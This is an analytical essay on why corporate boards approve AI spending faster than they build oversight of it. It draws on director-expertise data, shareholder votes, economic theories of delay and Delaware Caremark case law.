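According to the Conference Board's release, disclosed AI expertise among S&P 500 directors rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025. Over the same years, cybersecurity expertise rose from 15% to 27% and technology expertise from 20% to 51%. *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026) gives a much higher number for AI, with 37% of S&P 500 companies citing AI experience for at least one director in 2026, up from 11% in 2022.

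The two results are closer than they look, because the 2.7% is almost certainly a share of directors and the 37% is a share of companies. The release is unclear, since one of its headings refers to companies. 500 boards averaging 10.7 directors have about 5,350 seats, and 2.7% of those is about 144. If each of these directors sat on a different board, 29% of companies would have one. Henderson and Smith also counted directors, and found that 5% had AI experience in 2026.

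The rest of the difference probably comes from the dates and what counts as expertise. Rizak and Lomax counted as experts anyone with a certificate in AI and anyone who had worked for, or sat on the board of, a company in AI or a "relevant industry". Companies can also add expertise without adding a director. Niemann found that most companies that updated directors' biographies to include AI experience did so for people already on the board. Some of those directors had presumably learned about AI since joining, but others may have had the experience all along.

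Niemann reports that 44% of Fortune 100 companies mention AI in describing directors' qualifications, but not all of them have a director with AI expertise. Morrison (2025), in *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends*, breaks the figure down into 35% that had such a director and 15% that listed AI expertise as something they wanted on the board, with some companies in both groups.

### What the largest spenders disclose

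Filings are a much better record of spending than of oversight. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each report what they paid for property and equipment in an audited cash-flow statement. The total does not isolate AI, and at Amazon it includes warehouses, but it can be read directly, whereas measuring oversight requires someone to judge whether a company's wording counts as evidence of it.

In October 2026, Meta announced that it would sell up to $95 billion of stock to pay for data centres (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock to finance AI infrastructure*). The first transactions are worth $35 billion, and Meta expects to raise up to $60 billion more by selling shares gradually from early 2027. Its largest site, in Louisiana, will provide five gigawatts of computing capacity and need ten new power plants.

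Meta disclosed in its 2025 proxy statement that the board's Privacy and Product Compliance Committee oversees AI, with a remit that includes "artificial intelligence development and implementation". Wenger notes that Meta disclosed neither its directors' skills nor any continuing education for them, and that some shareholders may find this insufficient for a company so dependent on AI.

Meta names an overseer for AI, so it does not lag by that measure. But a company counts the same whether it is raising $95 billion for data centres or has an audit committee that is told about a few chatbots, so the counts cannot show whether oversight has grown with spending. A researcher would have to read what each committee covers to find out, and even then would learn little about how often the committee discusses AI or how well it understands it.

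### What shareholders have asked for

Shareholders can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, though most such votes are advisory. In *2026 Proxy Season Review*, Marchis-Mouren and Lapore (2026) counted 24 AI proposals at American companies in the first half of 2026, up from 18 in 2025. Fifteen went to a vote, and none passed. Six of the 24 were for more board or committee oversight of AI risks, and seven were about AI's environmental footprint.

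Investors gave much more support to practical requests than to proposals for AI oversight. Proposals about water, energy, climate commitments and data practices averaged 10% to 22% support, depending on the subject. Proposals for new oversight structures or broader rules for responsible AI generally got 0% to 4%, if they reached a vote.

At some technology companies, founders' extra votes make it hard to see what outside shareholders think. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that a proposal to give every share one vote, which officially got 31%, would have got 96% without the shares that carry ten votes each. Value the Markets' *Alphabet's Shareholder Meeting Reveals Governance Challenges in AI and Water Management* reported that a proposal to write AI risks into the charter of Alphabet's audit committee also failed. Extra votes cannot fully explain the low support for AI proposals,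 because IBM has no shares with extra votes and its 2026 AI proposal got 2.4%, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026).

These votes are surprising given what investors say they want. In a 2024 Glass Lewis survey that Wenger describes, 65% of American investors thought all companies should clearly disclose how the board oversees AI, and 49% wanted the responsibility written into a charter or similar document. The survey presumably counted each investor once, but votes are counted by share, so a few very large funds can decide the result. An investor may also favour disclosure in general but vote against a proposal at a company that already provides it. Alphabet's board used this argument, pointing to the oversight it already had.

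The proxy advisers now check for several signs of AI oversight. ISS records in its ratings data whether a company discloses board oversight of AI, a director with AI skills and an AI policy. Wenger looked for the same three things, as well as director education and a discussion of AI risks in the company's filings. Investors can see from these checks what the advisers consider good practice, but the advisers do not automatically recommend voting against the directors of a company that fails them.

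There is little sign that directors have lost votes over any of this. Henderson and Smith found that chairs of audit, risk and technology committees, the ones most likely to oversee AI, averaged 97% support in 2026, compared with 92% for chairs of nominating and governance committees. ISS backed only 13% of shareholder proposals on social issues, a category that can include AI, in 2026 and 15% in 2025, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Staying Alive* (2026).

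### Charters, minutes and AI washing

A board may oversee AI well and never mention it in a filing. EY gave a similar warning with its count of cybersecurity disclosures, noting that companies may be doing things they don't disclose. It is just as easy to overestimate oversight, because a charter or formal policy may name AI even if the committee never discusses it.

Wenger's numbers give some reason to doubt that these disclosures are good signs of serious oversight. Among S&P 100 companies, 54% disclosed board oversight, 45% had an AI policy and 28% had both. If the two were unrelated, about 24% would have both (0.54 × 0.45). So a company that discloses oversight is only slightly more likely to have a policy than the group as a whole. If both were signs of a board that took AI seriously, they should occur together much more often.

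Board minutes would be better evidence, but shareholders usually see them only after a formal legal demand. *Operational AI Washing* (Coleman, King and Janvier, 2026) compares two invented entries. In one, the chief technology officer gives an update on AI and the board takes no action. In the other, directors ask about a backlog of untested models, request written answers within 30 days and schedule a follow-up. Committees with identical charters could produce either entry.

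Some companies also make false or exaggerated claims about their use of AI, a practice called AI washing. A company might say it uses a tool across its business when engineers are still testing it. Niemann reports that the SEC took action against companies for AI washing in its 2024 fiscal year and later sued a start-up for allegedly misleading investors about its use of AI. Under its current chair, Paul Atkins, the agency has moved away from new disclosure rules but still pursues fraud.

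AI washing makes filings less reliable as evidence of how much companies use AI. The threat of lawsuits may also make companies more cautious about describing their oversight. A company that advertises rigorous testing of every model gives investors a specific claim to challenge after a failure, so it may be safer to say only that the audit committee oversees technology risk. Researchers searching for the word "AI" would miss a company that did this, even if its oversight were better. Coleman and colleagues recommend that companies check every public claim about AI against their latest internal technical assessment before making it.

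## Economic and organisational explanations of the lag

Surveys and filings suggest that many companies spend on AI before their boards oversee its risks, but they don't show why. Economists and sociologists described several possible causes decades before ChatGPT, mostly while studying other problems, such as teachers' pay or the growth of bureaucracy. More than one could apply to the same company. Each would produce the longest lags in different kinds of companies, so a researcher with good data could tell them apart.

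### Work that is hard to measure

Some schools pay teachers according to their pupils' scores on tests of basic skills. Critics argue that teachers will then neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) turned this argument into a general model of people who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure.

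In one version of the model, a builder remodelling a house divides attention between work the owner can't measure, such as care over details, and work the owner can measure, such as finishing on time. The owner pays a fixed sum plus a bonus that rises with measured performance. Attention to either task takes the same effort, but only finishing on time earns a bonus, so if there is any bonus the builder will neglect the details entirely. If the job is worthless without some care over details, the owner should pay no bonus. The model assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and that on a fixed wage they will divide it as the employer asks.

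Executives' bonuses and shares reward revenue, profit and growth, which AI spending is supposed to increase. Good oversight mostly prevents accidents, and nobody can count the accidents it prevented. Outside directors usually get a fixed fee and some shares, with no bonus for approving projects, so pay incentives explain the behaviour of the managers who supply the board's information better than they explain the behaviour of the board.

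If this explanation is right, the lag should be longest where executives' pay depends most on short-term results, and a bonus for AI adoption should make it longer. The lag should also depend on how tasks are divided among executives. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should make one person responsible for each task, and should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. PwC's advice to make one executive accountable for AI agrees with the first finding. But PwC would accept the chief operating officer, who may well have a bonus that depends on getting AI into use. The second finding counts against that choice, because it would combine AI adoption with oversight, which is harder to measure.

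The best evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite is that electronics companies tended to use their own sales staff, rather than independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. The evidence for boards is only suggestive. Few boards in NACD's survey had set measures for management's reports on AI, so oversight probably remains the unmeasured task at most companies.

### What the chief executive tells the board

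Boards both advise and monitor chief executives, and the two roles can conflict. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira modelled a chief executive deciding how much to tell the board. A better-informed board gives better advice but is also better able to overrule the chief executive. Independent directors are tougher monitors, so the chief executive has more reason to keep things from them. A board friendlier to management may therefore learn more.

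To get money for a chatbot, a chief executive has to explain what it could do for the company, but the approval process does not require them to report how often it is wrong. The board can therefore approve the spending after a good presentation without having the information it needs to oversee the chatbot.

This implies that, among companies with similar AI risks, those with tougher and more independent boards should lag more, which most advice on governance would not lead us to expect. The difference should shrink where directors hear about problems from internal auditors or outside testers, because the chief executive no longer controls what they know. It should also be smaller in countries such as Germany, where large companies have a separate supervisory board to do the monitoring. Large American companies are a poor test of the first prediction because independent directors dominate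 nearly all their boards.

The model also assumes that the chief executive has something to hide, but the chief executive of Corran, the invented delivery company, had no list of its AI systems. IBM's survey of technology executives suggests that this kind of ignorance is common. Concealment could explain why a board hears late about faults in a prominent project, but not why it hears late about tools the chief executive doesn't know about.

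### Copying rivals

Managers sometimes copy other managers' investments even when their own information suggests they shouldn't. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this can be rational for people who care about their reputations, although it is wasteful for society.

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Each receives a private signal about whether the investment will pay. Smart managers' signals contain information and dumb managers' signals are noise, but no manager knows which kind he is. Employers later judge each manager by his decision and by how the investment turned out, and the managers care only about that judgement. By assumption, smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, because they are looking at the same evidence. Employers are therefore more likely to think a manager is dumb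 if he fails alone than if he fails along with a rival, which may look like bad luck.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, found that managers in this model will usually copy even without shared mistakes. Suppose half of managers are smart, a smart manager's signal is right 80% of the time and a dumb one's 50%, and the investment starts with a 60% chance of success. The first manager gets a good signal and invests. The second gets a bad signal, which cancels the first signal and leaves the chance of success at 60%.

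If employers take each decision as a sign of what the manager believed, a manager who turns out to be right has a 61.5% chance of being smart, and one who turns out to be wrong has a 28.6% chance. The second manager's expected rating is then

- 0.6 × 61.5% + 0.4 × 28.6% ≈ 48% for investing;
- 0.6 × 28.6% + 0.4 × 61.5% ≈ 42% for refusing.

So the second manager invests whatever his signal is. If success earns $10 million and failure loses $20 million, the company loses $2 million on average when he ignores a bad signal. The first manager's decision was sensible, because a good signal alone had raised the chance of success to 74%.

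People can also copy others for reasons unrelated to reputation. Ottaviani and Sørensen compare the reputational model with one in which people invest their own money and follow others because earlier decisions provide evidence. Founders who control their companies could help to distinguish the two explanations, since nobody can fire them for being wrong. If they rush into AI as quickly as hired chief executives do, fear of losing one's job is probably not the main cause.

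*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* offers a more direct test, using a model in which managers with high reputations copy less because they trust their own information more and can better survive a bad result. Copying is more likely when experts' information is very similar. New chief executives should therefore be keener than established ones to match rivals' AI spending, especially in industries where everyone hires the same few consultants. Large-scale copying would have precedents. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) study herding as a source of business cycles and point to many past technologies that brought huge investment followed by a severe downturn.

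Copying among companies explains fast spending better than slow oversight. It can explain the lag only if companies copy their rivals' spending but not their oversight. This is plausible, because a company can see that a rival is building a data centre but can't see what the rival's audit committee asks about chatbot errors. Once companies begin to disclose their oversight, however, it should spread through an industry as quickly as the spending did. The rapid spread of AI policies among large companies in continental Europe looks like copying, though the European Union's AI law could also have caused it.

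### Waiting for something to go wrong

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March found that managers set targets and look for better ways of doing things when they miss one, rather than constantly. They start the search close to the problem and to what they already do. Companies also build up spare resources in good years, which can pay for projects that managers would reject in lean ones.

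A rich company may therefore try AI without a problem for it to solve, but it looks for ways to control AI only after something has gone wrong. The resulting controls will be narrow. After the chatbot's customs error, Corran's audit committee dealt with customs questions but didn't ask which other subjects the tests had missed.

Serious failures are too rare to reliably prompt boards to build oversight. A company with a 3% chance of a serious AI failure each year has a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of getting through ten years without one. Its directors could reasonably take this as proof that their arrangements work.

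To test this explanation, a researcher could compare what boards do after a rival's accident with what they do after a rival announces a new AI committee. If boards mostly respond to failures, the accident should have more effect, and the changes should address that kind of accident. If they mostly copy each other, the announcement alone should prompt changes. Failures can't be the only prompt, since about half of the public company boards in NACD's survey had assessed the risks of AI, and so many are unlikely to have already suffered a serious failure.

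### Oversight for show

Much of a company's formal structure may exist because outsiders expect it. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that modern societies share ideas about what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. They called these ideas myths because people take them for granted whether or not they work. An organisation that adopts them looks responsible and finds it easier to get support. But the formal rules often get in the way of the work, so organisations depart from them in practice and avoid inspecting the results too closely.

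*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) argues that American law can make this worse. In many areas of law, a company faces smaller penalties, or none, if it can show that it had an "effective" system for preventing misconduct. Courts find it hard to judge whether a system works, especially after the event, while a company can easily copy the outward signs of one that does. The federal sentencing guidelines discussed in the paper state that failing to prevent an offence does not by itself make a programme ineffective. This rule is fair because no system catches everything, but it also protects programmes that catch nothing.

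Krawiec gives two reasons why a company might choose a compliance system that doesn't work. Misconduct may be profitable for the company because penalties are low or detection is unlikely, or it may benefit managers who bear few of the losses. She accepts that most managers probably want to obey the law. But they too have to buy the expected codes and training, because a court may treat them harshly otherwise. The result can be a lot of expensive compliance work with little effect.

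For AI, this would mean that policies and committee charters spread quickly while oversight itself lags as far behind as before. Companies with little AI risk would adopt such policies and charters about as readily as companies with a lot. This is consistent with the weak link Wenger found between disclosing oversight and having an AI policy, and with NACD's survey, in which governance frameworks were far more common than measures.

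But a serious board might also adopt a framework first and add the measures later. Corran followed roughly that order, and a survey in May would have found that it had a committee responsible for AI but no figures. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to return to the same companies a year or two later. Most boards should have measures by then if they are building oversight in good faith, but not if the framework was for show.

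### When it makes sense to wait

It's difficult to design good controls for a technology before knowing how people will use it, so a board that delays oversight isn't necessarily lazy, badly informed or insincere. Corran, for example, couldn't have written a useful test for its chatbot without some idea of what customers would ask.

Real options theory, which the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), gives a precise version of this argument. A company that can invest now or later has something like a financial option, a right to buy without an obligation to. Investing now uses up the option. If the company can't get its money back and expects to learn something useful by waiting, the investment has to be worth at least its cost plus the value of the lost option.

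Controls on AI can meet these conditions, because testing software built for one model may be useless for its replacement six months later, and a new board committee is awkward to abolish. If Uber had designed detailed controls when it set its 2026 AI budget, before coding agents became so popular, those controls would probably have suited the wrong tools.

The same argument also applies to AI spending, since a half-built data centre is much harder to undo than an oversight committee. To justify spending now and overseeing later, a board needs another reason, such as that rivals will take its customers if it waits, or that it can cancel its AI subscriptions at short notice.

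A company also learns little by waiting unless someone is keeping records. Corran's chatbot answered customers for months before the company had an error log. The case for delay is therefore strongest for expensive, specialised controls. It is weak for naming a responsible executive, listing the systems in use and recording their mistakes, because these steps cost little and produce the information the board is supposedly waiting for.

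David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the main danger of waiting in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the harm is clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A company that waits to learn more may therefore lose the chance to change course cheaply. If Corran dismisses its customer-service staff, for example, switching off the chatbot would leave customers with nobody to ask.

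Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to correct. He did not recommend trying to control everything from the start, because his own argument implies that people would get much of it wrong. Corran could have kept some of its staff for the first year, or signed a short contract with the chatbot's supplier. Collingridge was writing about whole societies, and most companies can get rid of a chatbot far more easily than a country can get rid of cars. His argument applies more strongly to a company that has reorganised itself around AI.

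If boards delay oversight for good reasons, the lag should vary with the risk. It should be short for systems that are well understood or could do lasting harm, and longer for cheap experiments. None of the other explanations predicts this pattern.

### What a year of delay costs

Suppose that a company's AI systems create a 3% chance each year of a $200 million loss. Oversight would cost $2 million a year and cut the chance to 1%. On average it would save

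(0.03 − 0.01) × $200 million = $4 million a year,

leaving a net gain of $2 million. Oversight breaks even if it cuts the chance by one percentage point, since 1% of $200 million is $2 million. The board can therefore be quite wrong about how well oversight works and still be right to pay for it.

Now suppose that after a year of learning, the company could run equally good controls for $1.5 million a year. By waiting, it gives up a net gain of $2 million in the first year and then saves $500,000 in each later year compared with the more expensive controls. It takes four of those later years to catch up. But the company might also start now and switch to the cheaper controls when it has learned how to build them. Ignoring interest, the net gains are:

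| Choice | Over 3 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Start now and keep the $2 million controls | $6 million | $20 million |
| Wait a year, then start the $1.5 million controls | $5 million | $22.5 million |
| Start now and switch after a year, if switching is free | $7 million | $24.5 million |

Waiting is the best choice only if the company will use the controls for more than five years, including the year of waiting, and switching would cost more than $2 million. The calculation favours waiting by assuming that a company would learn as much in that year without oversight as with it.

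Waiting looks better if the company uses AI very little at first. If a small trial carries a tenth of the risk, oversight cuts the yearly chance of loss from 0.3% to 0.1% and saves only $400,000. The company should then put off the $2 million controls until the full launch, as long as they are ready by then.

Directors may instead weigh their own gains and losses. Suppose ten directors together own 0.1% of the shares. Their share of the company's $2 million gain is $2,000 a year, or $200 each, for perhaps 40 hours of extra reading and meetings. If they own no shares and bear none of the loss, even one extra hour leaves them worse off. The law rarely makes directors pay for such a loss themselves. They still have their consciences, and they may worry about losing their seats or reputations, though on Scharfstein and Stein's reasoning they will worry less if every rival's board has made the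 same mistake. If these incentives matter in practice, boards whose directors own a lot of shares should lag less.

Even directors who own the whole company might not pay for enough oversight. Suppose half of the $200 million loss falls on customers who never get their money back. Oversight then saves the company 2% of $100 million, which is exactly the $2 million it costs, so the owners gain nothing from it. It also saves the customers $2 million a year, but they have no vote on the board.

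## What Delaware law asks of directors

Directors who bear almost none of the loss from an AI failure might still oversee AI carefully if a court could make them pay for neglecting it. For most large American companies, that court is in Delaware, where about two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated. American judges decide disputes about directors' duties under the law of the state where the company is incorporated. The law firm Cohen Milstein (2019) notes that Delaware's decisions often serve as a model for other states. OpenAI and Anthropic are also Delaware companies, but both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

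Directors of Delaware corporations owe their company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and think before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own, and it includes acting in good faith. A director with no conflict of interest can therefore breach the duty of loyalty by knowingly neglecting the job.

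### Why spending decisions are safe

Suppose Corran's chatbot had saved no money, and a shareholder wanted the directors to repay what the company spent on it. The loss was Corran's, so the shareholder would have to bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf. The board normally decides whether a company sues, so the shareholder must either ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. The directors would be deciding whether to sue themselves, but that alone doesn't make asking futile. At the start of the case, before questioning witnesses, the shareholder must give specific facts suggesting that most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability.

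The shareholder then faces the business judgment rule, the presumption that courts will not second-guess an informed, disinterested, good-faith decision by directors. In a 2009 decision about the bank Citigroup, Delaware's trial court for these cases, the Court of Chancery, explained that judges review how directors reached a decision, not whether it was right. The court quoted an earlier ruling that directors are not liable even for a decision that a judge finds "stupid" or "irrational", as long as they followed a rational process or tried in good faith to help the company. To overcome the presumption, a shareholder must show that the directors had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent in informing themselves.

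In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), shareholders of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, successfully challenged the board's approval of the company's sale. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive, had negotiated a price of $55 a share, well above the market price. The directors approved the deal in a meeting of about two hours, after a 20-minute talk from Van Gorkom. They had no valuation study and had not read the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent, although nobody had shown that they were dishonest or stood to gain.

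The decision alarmed directors and their insurers, and in 1986 the Delaware legislature passed section 102(b)(7) of its corporation law. It lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. This protection, called exculpation, is now standard at large Delaware companies. Directors who have it would owe nothing for repeating the Trans Union board's mistake. A court could still block a sale before it went through, because exculpation covers only damages, but that power does little for a shareholder who objects to money the company has already spent on software.

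Corran's directors approved $6 million for AI in a morning, after one question. Even if a judge found this grossly negligent, which is unlikely when the spending is a small part of an annual budget, an exculpation provision would protect them. The shareholder would need to show something worse, such as a director secretly owning part of the chatbot's supplier.

### How the duty of oversight developed

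The business judgment rule protects decisions, so it doesn't directly cover a board that never considered a problem. Delaware's courts at first required little of such boards. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), shareholders sued the directors of a company whose employees had broken antitrust law. The Delaware Supreme Court held that, without cause for suspicion, directors had no duty to set up "a corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing.

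The Court of Chancery read that decision narrowly in *Caremark* (1996). Employees of Caremark, a health-care company, had allegedly broken a federal law against paying for patient referrals, and the court had to decide whether to approve a settlement of the resulting suit. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system that gives them the information they need. But he required a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight for liability. He thought this demanding test would probably benefit shareholders, because it would make qualified people more willing to join boards. Lawyers now call a suit alleging such an oversight failure a Caremark claim.

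Ten years later, the Delaware Supreme Court's *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) adopted Allen's standard and settled how it fits with the other duties. Directors can breach the duty of oversight in two ways:

- by utterly failing to put any reporting system or controls in place;
- by having a system but consciously failing to monitor it, which usually means ignoring red flags, warnings clear enough that ignoring them implies conscious disregard of duty.

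Either way, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. Knowingly failing to do it is bad faith, which breaches the duty of loyalty, so an exculpation clause in the company's charter doesn't protect them.

*Stone* shows how much a board can miss without being liable. AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches, held accounts for two men running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The bank failed to give the government legally required reports of suspicious transactions, and it paid $50 million in fines and penalties. A federal agency found that its anti-money-laundering programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight".

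The court nevertheless dismissed the suit. AmSouth had an officer responsible for the programme, who briefed the board every year, and a compliance department of 19 people. The audit committee reviewed the programme every quarter. The shareholders conceded that no red flags had reached the directors, so they could show only that a reasonable-looking system had failed. The Delaware Supreme Court said they were trying to "equate a bad outcome with bad faith".

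### No reporting system at an ice cream maker

In early 2015, listeria, a dangerous bacterium, contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. Blue Bell recalled all its products, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* (2019), investigators linked the outbreak to three deaths. Tests had found listeria in the company's plants since 2013.

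A shareholder used his legal right to inspect company records and found no sign in the minutes that the board had discussed food safety before the outbreak. According to JD Supra's account of the case, no committee was responsible for food safety, and the board had no regular process or schedule for hearing about it. Managers reported on operations in general and decided for themselves whether to mention food safety.

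In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit against Blue Bell's directors go ahead. Because the company made only ice cream, the court considered food safety "mission critical", meaning so central to what the company does that courts expect the board itself to monitor it. The directors argued that the company followed federal food rules and that managers kept the board informed about operations. The court replied that following the rules did not show that the board had its own system for monitoring food safety, and that the *Caremark* duty would be a "chimera" if reports at managers' discretion were enough.

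Spivey, Phillips and Pryor (2019), three lawyers writing in *Food Safety News*, thought that any one of several simple steps by Blue Bell's board might have defeated the claim. The law firm Goodwin (2019) highlighted the court's "bottom-line requirement" that a board at least try to set up an oversight system. Corran's board met that requirement within months. Even in January, before anyone had asked about the chatbot, a claim like Marchand's would probably have failed, because a delivery company's chatbot is hardly mission critical and the board had an audit committee for general compliance. Directors of a company whose only product is an AI system that gives medical advice would have a much weaker defence.

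### Ignored warnings at a drug company

Clovis Oncology had no drugs on the market, and its most promising candidate was Roci, a lung cancer treatment. The main measure of Roci's success was the share of patients whose tumours shrank, and the clinical trial's rules counted a patient only if a later scan confirmed the shrinkage. Clovis told investors the rate was about 60%, but the confirmed figure it published in November 2015 was as low as 28% to 34%. Its shares fell 70%, wiping out more than $1 billion of the company's value.

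Shareholders first argued that the board had no system for overseeing the trial. That argument failed because a board committee was responsible for compliance with drug regulations, and directors spent hours discussing Roci at their meetings. But the shareholders also had about 3,000 pages of company records. These included slides shown to the board that labelled the response rate "unconfirmed" while managers publicly described it as meeting the trial's standard. One slide showed Roci's partly unconfirmed 46% beside a rival drug's confirmed rate.

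Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019) that these facts, if true, showed a board ignoring red flags about a mission-critical product. Several directors' long careers in drug development mattered because they could hardly say that they had not understood the slides. The directors disputed that the rules required confirmed results, but Slights could not settle this so early in the case. He also warned that the shareholders might struggle to show that poor oversight had caused the loss, because Roci may not have worked.

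Under *Marchand*, having no reports on a mission-critical risk is itself grounds for a suit, so avoiding detailed figures on AI errors is a bad strategy for risks of that kind. For other risks, directors do have a reason not to ask, since shareholders may later obtain the figures. Clovis's board got into trouble over information that a less attentive board might never have seen. Even so, directors are safer if they ask for the figures and act on them. Corran's audit committee responded to the customs error within days, so it would have little to fear from its records.

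### Officers who keep bad news from the board

With *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery became the first Delaware court to hold expressly that executives who are not directors also owe a duty of oversight. It reasoned partly that boards depend on executives for information. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, who ran human resources at McDonald's until the company fired him in 2019, had ignored red flags about sexual harassment. Executives generally have to watch only their own area, but within it they must set up ways of collecting information and report serious warnings upward.

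This duty could apply to the chief AI officer or anyone else responsible for a company's AI systems. An executive who knows that a hiring tool rejects qualified women and keeps this from the board could be acting in bad faith. Delaware has allowed companies to exculpate senior officers since 2022, but not in derivative suits, so in principle officers have less protection than directors.

In practice, courts may rarely hold officers liable for breaching the new duty. About five weeks later, the court dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors (Goodwin, 2023). Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) explains that the whole suit then failed because the shareholders had not first asked the board to sue. Directors who are not at risk of liability themselves can decide whether to sue an officer, and they may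 prefer to fire him quietly.

### Business risk and breaches of law

AmSouth, Blue Bell and Clovis all operated under detailed regulations. Citigroup's shareholders, by contrast, complained about the bank's heavy losses on securities tied to subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit. They said the directors had ignored signs of trouble in the housing market, and they presented this as a Caremark claim.

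The court saw the suit as an attempt to hold directors liable for business decisions that had turned out badly, and dismissed everything except a claim about the departing chief executive's pay. Companies earn money by taking risks, and a housing downturn looks much more predictable afterwards than it did at the time. If judges could label every loss a failure of oversight, they would second-guess the decisions that the business judgment rule protects. Gentile and Christensen (2009), two Delaware lawyers, concluded that a duty to oversee business risk exists in theory but is even harder to enforce than an ordinary Caremark claim.

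Breaches of positive law, meaning binding statutes and regulations, are different because directors have no discretion to commit them. A board may accept a 10% chance that a new product will fail, but it may not decide that breaking discrimination law is worth the fines. A judge can also compare a company's conduct with a written rule, without working out how much risk a sensible bank would have taken.

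The distinction has little to do with how serious an AI risk is. Corran's tool for screening job applicants breaks long-standing law if it discriminates by race, whereas a route planner that wastes fuel or a chatbot that drives customers away is a bad business decision. A powerful AI system that could do great harm without breaking any existing rule would be closer to a business risk, like the route planner, at least until legislators act.

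A new law can turn a business risk into a legal one. *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), an article by the law firm Akin, describes California rules for automated systems that replace human decisions, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional. If a regulator treated each of 2,000 job applicants as a separate violation, an unintentional breach could cost up to $5 million. A board that ignored repeated warnings about such a system would be much easier to sue than one that ignored a disappointing return on AI spending.

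### Whether the law causes the lag

Delaware law can seem to explain by itself why boards approve AI spending faster than they build oversight of it. Directors can approve the spending with almost no risk of a successful lawsuit, and they will rarely be held liable for overseeing it poorly.

The business judgment rule protects refusals as well as approvals. Corran's directors would have been just as safe if they had rejected the chatbot, so the rule can't explain why they wanted it. Directors face slightly more liability for neglecting oversight than for spending carelessly, because exculpation covers a careless vote on spending but not a conscious failure to oversee. A director thinking only about lawsuits would vote on the budget as she liked, then make sure the board received some reports on the company's central legal risks.

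She would have little legal reason to go further. Take again the company with a 3% chance each year of a $200 million AI loss, which full oversight would leave $2 million a year better off on average. Suppose that a bare reporting system costs only $100,000 but cuts the chance to just 2.8%. It saves

(0.03 − 0.028) × $200 million = $400,000 a year,

for a net gain of $300,000. The company would be $1.7 million a year better off with full oversight, but the directors would be nearly as safe from a Caremark claim with the bare system. AmSouth's directors were safe with a system that a federal agency had found inadequate.

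The law also sets no deadline for building oversight. Corran took nine months to get working oversight, but its directors had started asking questions in February, so no judge would call that an "utter failure" to attempt it. The threat of liability therefore does little to shorten a delay of months, though it might deter a board from doing nothing about a central risk for years.

Most of the public company boards in NACD's survey had not written AI into a committee charter. Doing so takes only a sentence, so almost all boards would have done it by now if fear of lawsuits were driving them to do the legal minimum. Many directors may not think of AI as a legal risk, or may believe their general compliance reports already satisfy the duty. At companies where AI is a minor tool, they are probably right.

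The *Caremark* standard is also older than the AI boom and applies equally to every Delaware company, so it can't explain why some boards lag much more than others. The threat of liability seldom speeds up oversight that bonuses, copying or a lack of information have slowed.

### Whether AI calls for a stricter duty

In *Algorithmic Oversight* (2026), the law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that AI changes the evidence of good faith under the *Caremark* standard, but not the standard itself. He focuses mainly on companies that use AI for oversight, such as a bank whose software searches for money laundering. If the software misses a crime, the directors haven't consciously ignored a warning, because they never received one.

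But the directors may have received signs that the software was failing. Matera's examples include a model whose performance is declining and a gap between what the software reports and what regulators or whistleblowers say. Suppose the bank's system raises half as many alerts as last year while inquiries from regulators double. A board that sees both figures and does nothing could be ignoring a red flag about the system, even if it knows of no particular crime. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts, but Matera thinks they have to reconsider that reliance from time to time. Minutes, test results and records of who was responsible would show whether they had done so.

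Matera's reading of the existing law is sensible, although one of his supporting examples is wrong. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he writes that liability in *Stone* was based on a failure to respond to repeated violations. But the court found no basis for liability, and the shareholders had conceded that there were no red flags. Under *Stone*, signs of a failing system don't count against directors who never see them.

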